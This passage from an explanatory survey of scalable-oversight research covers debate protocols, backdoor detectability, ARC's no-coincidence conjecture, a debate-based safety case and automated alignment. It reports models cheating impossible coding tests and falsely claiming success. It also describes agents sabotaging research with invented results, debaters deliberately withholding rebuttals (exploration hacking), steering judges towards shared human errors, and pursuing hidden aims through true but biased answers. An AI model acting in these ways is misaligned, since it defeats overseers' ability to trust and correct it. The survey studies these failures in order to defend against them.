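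The procedure seems to work for competition mathematics. Experts confirmed that the final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Its proofs of the problems it fully solved passed all 64 checks, and where it failed, it could usually identify the real gaps in its own work. A person can read proofs of such problems in full, so these results don't show what would happen with an argument too long for anyone to check.

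Shao and colleagues also found that a model asked to write and assess a proof in one response tended to label it correct, even when the separate verifier easily found errors. Training the model to assess its own proofs honestly reduced this problem. A planted-flaw test can thus underestimate what a model could find after training as a critic, and can overestimate what the model will report when it has a reason to approve the work.

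### When hidden behaviour can be detected

All these experiments rely on samples, so a good score on a few hundred arguments says little about a failure that occurs once in a billion cases. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study when an efficient test for such a rare failure exists. They consider functions that answer yes or no, and define a game between an attacker and a defender:

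1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f from an agreed class.
2. A random draw from that distribution selects one input, the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second function from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on the trigger, but may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, each with probability 1/2, and must say which.

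The defender can read the function's full description. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some defender wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. The trigger has to be random because choosing it would make the attacker's task too easy. The defender also needs a particular input to examine. Christiano and colleagues cite Goldwasser and colleagues (2022), who showed that an alteration can be undetectable to someone who has only the model and no suspect input.

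With unlimited computation, the defender's chances depend on the class's VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of inputs on which its functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. For example, rules of the form "yes if the number is above some threshold" have a VC dimension of 1. They can give either answer for a single number, but no such rule gives yes for 3 and no for 5. The best possible defender fails with a probability of order dε, up to the 50 per cent that guessing would give.

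The defender does this by learning what a normal function in the class would output. It takes random examples of the function's behaviour, predicts the output on the suspect input, and repeats this with fresh examples. It flags the input if most predictions disagree with the function's actual output. Suppose ε is one in a million and d is 100. Each prediction can then use about 200,000 examples, with at most a 20 per cent chance that at least one of them is an altered input. With enough repetitions, the defender fails about 0.15 per cent of the time.

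This method can take exponential time, but it becomes efficient if the class is efficiently learnable. In an efficiently learnable class, a polynomial-time algorithm can use random examples of any function to find a rule that very probably agrees with it on nearly all inputs. Efficient learnability therefore implies efficient defendability, but the converse is false, because a defender can look for signs of alteration without learning the function. Christiano and colleagues construct a class of essentially random functions, each with one listed exceptional input. No algorithm can learn these functions efficiently, but a defender only has to check whether the suspect input is the listed exception.

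Decision trees are a more natural example. A decision tree checks one input bit after another until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. Suppose all inputs are equally likely, the tree has at most 1,000 leaves, and ε is 2⁻⁶⁰. If the trigger reaches a leaf after a checks in the original tree and after b checks in the altered one, the trees disagree on every input that matches the trigger on those bits. Such inputs make up at least 2⁻⁽ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁾ of all inputs, so a + b must be at least 60, and at least one of the paths must have 30 or more checks.

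Fewer than one random input in a million goes through 30 or more checks in a tree with 1,000 leaves. Since the trigger was random with respect to the original tree, the long path is almost certainly in the altered one. The defender can therefore run the tree once and raise the alarm if the run takes at least 30 checks.

No such shortcut exists for general programs. Christiano and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that polynomial-size logic circuits are not efficiently defendable, meaning that against some attackers no polynomial-time defender does noticeably better than tossing a coin. One of these assumptions is that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, which means rewriting programs so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two programs with the same behaviour a rewritten version came from. A defender with unlimited time could still win, because the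 VC dimension of these circuits grows only polynomially and ε can be exponentially small. The defender has the evidence of the alteration but lacks the computing time to recognise it, much as an honest debater can have the whole of an obfuscated argument and still not find the flaw.

A neural network can also be written as a logic circuit, so under these assumptions no efficient detector can work for every network. The theorem doesn't show that ordinary training produces difficult networks. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether shallow circuits, with only logarithmically many layers, are efficiently defendable.

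### Explanations for unlikely behaviour

A developer may also want to know that a system never behaves in a certain way. This is a coNP claim, so it may have no short proof. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* proposes that such claims may still have short explanations if they would otherwise be very unlikely. The idea comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who suggested that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If 11 per cent of the digits of π were threes instead of 10 per cent, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation.

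To make the principle precise, the Alignment Research Center uses reversible circuits, which map strings of 3n bits to strings of 3n bits so that no two inputs produce the same output. A circuit has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. Suppose n is 10. About a million inputs end in ten zeros. If a circuit rearranged all the strings at random, each of these inputs would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. The expected number of such cases would be about 1,024, and the chance of none would be roughly 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

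The computational no-coincidence conjecture states that there is a polynomial-time verifier V with two properties:

- For every circuit with property P, some explanation of polynomial length makes V accept.
- For 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, no explanation makes V accept.

If the figure were 100 per cent, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most theorists reject. At 99 per cent, V may accept some circuits that don't have property P, so an accepted explanation is strong evidence only for circuits that resemble random ones. This seriously limits its use in oversight, because a dishonest system may have been built to look as if it had an explanation.

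The choice of property matters because sampling would make some versions trivial. In an early version, the coincidence was that a circuit outputs 1 on every input, which a verifier could check by trying a few random inputs. A typical circuit that lacks property P violates it on only one relevant input in 2ⁿ, so a small sample would not show whether a circuit has the property.

The conjecture is unproved, and the Center's researchers suspect that it can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics even if true, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has property P by pure chance. They still think finding a specific verifier that probably works is realistic. A later post, *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture*, proves that a slightly weaker version implies arbitrarily stronger ones if a further plausible assumption holds. The weaker version applies the 99 per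 cent condition only to random circuits without property P. Jacob Hilton of the Center accepts either version because he thinks it very likely that hardly any random circuits have the property.

Eric Neyman, also at the Center, reports that in experiments with small reversible circuits, those with property P had an obvious structure that explained it. This informal evidence is encouraging, but small circuits leave little room for structure that is hard to see.

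In 2025 the Alignment Research Center turned to a more concrete goal, which its *Competing with sampling* describes as outperforming random sampling at understanding a neural network's outputs. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the Center's researchers now have an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple type of network from its weights more efficiently than running the network on samples. The result holds on average over networks with random weights. Training adds structure that such an estimate would miss, so the estimator also needs an explanation of that structure as input.

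Obfuscation could make the structure impossible to recover from the finished weights, so the Center plans to watch training and record the structure as it forms. It is still unclear how to describe the structure or how to use the description. The *Mike's-Eye View* says that the Center doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

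## What a correct protocol leaves unproved

A developer who has a protocol with a correct proof, and who can test real arguments for hidden difficulty, knows that judging an output reduces to checks that people can make. A system trained on those checks may still be unsafe. Its safety depends on whether training finds the honest strategy, whether people make the checks correctly, and how much damage a wrong answer can do.

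Irving divides the problem into two questions about the full computation that a protocol shortens. The first is whether that computation, and every slightly altered version of it, would be safe. The second is whether training for debate produces one of those versions. If people share a bias, the full computation may be unsafe regardless of how training goes.

### The safety case for debate

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Irving set out the whole argument for expecting a hypothetical AI system to be safe where it will be used. An argument of this kind, with its evidence, is called a safety case. The system is an agent, slightly more capable than people, that does research inside the AI company that built it. It works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours, long enough to do one or two weeks of human work, and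 sends out something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. The sketch focuses mostly on the danger of sabotage, such as a paper with invented results.

The developers train the agent by debate. The case that it is safe has four premises:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither debater could do much better with any other strategy.
2. In every such equilibrium, the agent's answers are wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
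3. The error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε, during deployment.
4. An agent with that error rate can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

There is little evidence for the premise about equilibrium. A theorem can show that a suitable pair of debaters exists, and developers can see when rewards stop rising. But rewards also stop rising when training gets stuck at a mediocre strategy that small changes don't improve. Buhl and colleagues point out that equilibria are easy to compute for leader-and-follower games small enough to write out as a table, but acknowledge that a game between language models isn't one of these. Resolution, a research organisation that Irving co-founded in 2026, notes that theorists have proved convergence to safe behaviour for some reinforcement-learning algorithms, but not for neural networks. The models that Guan and Hou trained barely learned to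 play. Irving said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026 that current models' accuracy decays after only a couple of turns of adversarial exchange.

The premise about errors at equilibrium has more support, because the corrected theorem on prover-estimator debate limits the share of wrong answers when arguments are stable. But the theorem takes the human answers and the rule for combining them as given, so the developer still has to show that the full computation, with a human verdict at the end of every branch, would give true answers.

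A correct protocol might still fail if, for example, a debater uses one word in two senses. Suppose Alice claims that goods are always insured, because the seller insures them until delivery and the buyer insures them from delivery. If "delivery" means dispatch in the seller's policy and arrival in the buyer's, both subclaims are true, but the goods are uninsured in transit. A person who judges only one subclaim can't notice the inconsistency. Cross-examination can expose it, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include cross-examination.

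To keep the error rate from drifting, the developers continue training during deployment. Debates evaluate every answer and action, and the developers update the model after every k decisions. Let ρ be the most damage that one decision can do, T the number of decisions, and ε′ the error rate that training leaves. The total loss compared with an aligned system is then at most of the order of ρk√T + ρε′T. With ρ = 1, k = 10 and ε′ = 1 per cent, and ignoring constants, the two terms are:

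| Decisions | Loss from slow adaptation, ρk√T | Loss from remaining errors, ρε′T |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

The loss from slow adaptation shrinks relative to the number of decisions, while the remaining errors do damage at a constant rate. Both are tolerable only if ρ is small. When one decision can cause a catastrophe, retraining comes too late, so the developer would need to know in advance that the model won't behave differently once deployed. Buhl and colleagues suggest debating possible actions before the agent takes them, but expect this to solve only part of the problem.

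The last premise depends on how many bad actions sabotage would take. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, 1 per cent are bad on average, and sabotage takes at least 30 bad actions. If the errors are independent, the chance that a run contains that many is less than one in a million. But a model that behaves perfectly in 99 runs and badly throughout the hundredth has the same average error rate. The sketch's safeguards against this include resetting the data centre, so that runs can't build on one another, and using a paper only if it passes several debates in a row. Its authors concede that copies of one model might coordinate without communicating. They don't think the overall argument is strong with current techniques.

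### Debaters that hold back

In the argument from equilibrium, a plateau in reward is a sign that the debaters have run out of better strategies, but reward can also level off because a model avoids certain strong moves. Training can reinforce only what a model tries, so the avoided moves never earn a reward and training never makes them more common. Researchers call this exploration hacking.

In debate, honesty is the best strategy because an opponent can win by rebutting a lie. The theorems rely on these rebuttals, which holding back would remove. If Bob never uses a certain kind of rebuttal, perhaps to keep people from learning about it, Alice can keep telling the lies it would have exposed. The debaters are often copies of one model, so they may well hold back the same kinds of rebuttal.

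The safety case therefore needs an exploration guarantee, Buhl and colleagues' term for evidence that the debaters aren't passing up substantial rewards. One of their ideas is to keep Alice's strategy fixed and train Bob further against her. If her payoff hardly falls, that is some evidence that she wasn't holding back, although Bob could also hold back during the extra training. Another is to draw many answers from a trusted model and see how much better the best one is, which gives a lower limit on what more exploration could achieve.

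They don't know how to obtain a robust guarantee and expect it to require methods for inspecting a model's internal workings. They are still optimistic about this line of research because forgone reward is easier to define formally than scheming. The guarantee is useful only if the judge usually rewards correct answers. Otherwise, thorough exploration makes the model better at exploiting the judge's mistakes.

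### Mistakes that people share

On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Irving gave an analogy from Go. A program trained for long enough against one opponent of fixed strength learns moves that beat that opponent but loses badly to a strong player. Debaters could similarly learn to exploit a human judge whose ability doesn't improve.

A majority vote among several people corrects random mistakes but not shared ones, and debaters can learn to steer towards the questions that people get wrong. Suppose people all misjudge the same 1 per cent of questions, scattered at random, and a dishonest Alice can choose among 500 final questions. The chance that they misjudge at least one of the 500 is over 99 per cent.

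In training, the judge is usually a model that imitates people, and it may make errors of its own. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes an experiment in which about half the judges began with a mistaken general belief. Debate helped the human judges correct themselves, but not the weaker AI judges. The result is encouraging about human judges, but people can't judge most of the debates in training.

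Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a partial remedy. He assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions in some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which ones. Bob then gets a limited veto:

1. Bob chooses a rule that marks some questions for rejection.
2. The rule may mark at most a fraction ε of the questions in μ.
3. Whenever the debate needs the human answer to a marked question, Bob may replace it with any answer he likes.

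If the assumption holds, Bob can use his veto to correct exactly the answers that people get wrong, so a false claim loses even when people share the same mistakes. But he can also overrule correct answers, so some true claims lose. With unlimited computation on both sides, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that holds no matter which fraction ε of the answers Bob changes.

Bob's rule would be too large to write out, so a saved copy of Bob takes its place. The judge asks the copy whether it rejects a question, then restores it to its saved state after each reply. The judge can enforce the limit on rejections by testing the copy on questions drawn from μ. If the limit is 0.1 per cent, a copy at the limit should reject about ten of 10,000 questions, while one that rejected 1 per cent would reject about 100. This test doesn't require anyone to answer the questions themselves. But the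 copy has to work out in advance how to treat every question that might come up, which could be very hard.

The choice of μ is a more basic problem. People may be right about 99.9 per cent of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters may ask strange questions that all fall in the other 0.1 per cent. The developer could instead measure errors on the questions the debaters ask, which can be observed, but would still have to assume that people are nearly always right about them.

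A commenter, Wei Dai, asked how any experiment could establish ε when there are often no known right answers to compare with people's answers. He also worried that Bob could use his whole veto on the claim under debate. The questions about one contract are a tiny fraction of all the questions people answer about contracts, so if Bob had seen the contract, he might overrule people's answers to every question about it. In reply to the question about ε, Irving said that a developer can sometimes estimate it by giving a larger and more expert team more time. Otherwise, the developer can raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task and then lower it a little. He admitted that this option "isn't amazing". The resulting ε may be below people's true error rate, because it is set by how much the system can tolerate while still making progress.

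*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) accounts for human error in its guarantee. The guarantee depends on two limits for each round, one on how often a check passes a false claim and one on how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Whoever uses the protocol has to supply both limits, so someone still has to measure human error.

### Winning honestly with another aim

A debater can win with true statements and still be pursuing something else. Holland and colleagues, whose work on hidden messages came up under doubly-efficient debate, describe such a debater as maximising

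Φ + λΨ.

Here Φ is 1 if the debater wins and 0 if it loses, Ψ measures some further effect of the debate, and λ is the weight the debater gives to that effect. The analysis covers every strategy whose average Φ is above a chosen threshold. If many arguments win equally often, the debater can pick the one with the highest Ψ without winning less often.

In one case, Alice shifts her probabilities slightly, which hardly affects her chance of winning. Holland and colleagues also give an example, here adapted to contracts, in which every answer is correct. Suppose a contract has 40 flaws, 30 in one half and 10 in the other, and a model has to report any one of them. If it searches at random until it finds a flaw, the flaw is in the worse half three times out of four. A reader who had no idea which half was worse can now be 75 per cent sure that it is the one with the reported flaw. If a second,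 independent search finds a flaw in the same half, the reader can be 90 per cent sure.

So far this is an unintended by-product of the search. But the model could also search one half more often to make the lawyers who drafted that half look careless, while still reporting only real flaws.

The safety case doesn't exclude such behaviour, because it defines honesty as giving correct answers. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that a paper could be true but subtly misleading, and that individually harmless errors could add up to harm. Holland and colleagues argue that an extra reward for accuracy isn't enough in general, since the debater may value its other aim more. Their check on Alice's average deviation works better against steady shifts. Under this check, a debater whose shift is large enough to detect wins at most 1 debate in 150, and one who doesn't shift wins at least 3 in 5. The check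 compares Alice's probabilities with those the instructions imply, so it can't detect bias in choices that the instructions leave open.

### Sound results with a shared flaw

The protocols assume that people can judge a question once it is small enough. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, study tasks where that assumption is doubtful. Fuzzy tasks lack a clear criterion of success. Some are still easy to judge, such as recognising a bus in a picture. Others are hard to supervise because human judgement about them is systematically flawed. An example is deciding how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned test model reveals about a new model.

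Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which AI agents research the safety of the next generation of agents. The research produces an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model isn't secretly pursuing a goal of its own. They assume that the agents aren't sabotaging the work, but argue that the assessment can still be badly wrong, because reviewers miss errors in individual results or because someone combines acceptable results incorrectly.

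Errors in AI research may be harder to catch than errors in human research, because training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. The paper cites developers' own reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 per cent of samples. Many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, so these figures are stronger evidence that the models tend to mislead than that they can do so undetected.

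Combining results is still a problem even if each one is acceptable. Ten papers may each provide evidence that the next model is safe but all rely on the same theory of how AI models behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten are unreliable, like the billing function tests that shared a faulty reference.

Comparing papers two at a time may not reveal that their errors are linked. Suppose that either exactly one of three papers is wrong or all three are, and that the four possibilities are equally likely. Each paper is then wrong half the time, and any two are wrong together a quarter of the time, as if their errors were independent. But all three are wrong together a quarter of the time, which is twice as often as if their errors were independent.

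In a debate, this problem arises in the rule for combining subclaims. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing protocols are unsuitable for overall safety assessments because they have no satisfactory way to combine uncertain answers that depend on one another. A suitable protocol would have to model how the answers depend on one another, and judging that is another fuzzy task.

Relying on a few key papers would make the links easier to trace, but somebody would have to trust the agent that selected them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent condense the whole body of research into a few new papers. A second agent would read only these and try to predict the original conclusions, and its success would measure how much the new papers had kept. People would have less to read, but the new papers could preserve a mistake that ran through all the originals.

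Their argument is mostly conceptual. Experiments eventually corrected physicists' long-held belief that light travels through an aether, but a mistaken safety assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous model before anyone found the error. How often such errors would occur is an empirical question. Breaking up a fuzzy task still helps if people judge the parts better than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues leave open how often that is true. They propose to test protocols on tasks that experts can judge and non-experts can't, and on finished research projects that the models haven't seen. Chen and colleagues name a related open problem, in which nobody knows how to do the task, so the verifier has no description of the computation.

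### Agreement on many objectives

People may also disagree about what a good answer is. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) studies how much N agents, some human and some AI, must communicate to agree about M objectives. Each agent has an expected value between 0 and 1 for each objective. The agents agree if, for every objective, any two agents' expected values differ by at most ε with probability above 1 − δ.

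Nayebi proves that there are cases in which every possible procedure needs on the order of

M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits of communication. For ten agents, ten objectives and ε = 0.01, that is about 6,600 bits, ignoring a constant factor. For a million objectives it is about 660 million.

The agents in this theorem may start from different beliefs, but they are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power and exchange messages without noise or deceit. These idealizations strengthen the result, because real agents would find agreement no easier. But the theorem shows only that some objectives and starting beliefs require this much communication, so a particular set of human values might need less.

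The bound rises to M × N² × (Dν + log(1/ε)) for a narrower family of procedures, in which each bit can change beliefs only by a limited factor and the agents first establish common starting beliefs in a prescribed way. Here D is the number of possible situations, which can be astronomically large, and ν measures how far apart the agents' beliefs start. Nayebi concludes that nobody can encode all human values and that developers should agree on a small set. He also concludes that reward hacking, in which a model earns high reward without doing what people want, is inevitable in large state spaces. The main proof he cites for this uses a constructed case with a situation so rare that procedures based on random sampling almost never encounter it. This is a worst-case result about one family of procedures, so "inevitable" seems too strong.

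The bounds have little direct bearing on debate or single-prover proofs. A debate settles one question using a fixed oracle, and the debaters never have to agree. Even if they and the judge had to agree on one objective to within 0.01, the general bound would be only about 60 bits, again ignoring the constant. The result about rare situations is more relevant, because random checks also tend to miss a single flaw in a long argument. But an opponent who knows where the flaw is can point to it without sampling.

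Nayebi's results are more relevant to deciding what the oracle should represent. If ten experts would judge a contract by different standards, someone has to choose or combine those standards before a protocol can preserve the right answer. Nayebi notes that debate relies on a correct and unbiased human judge.
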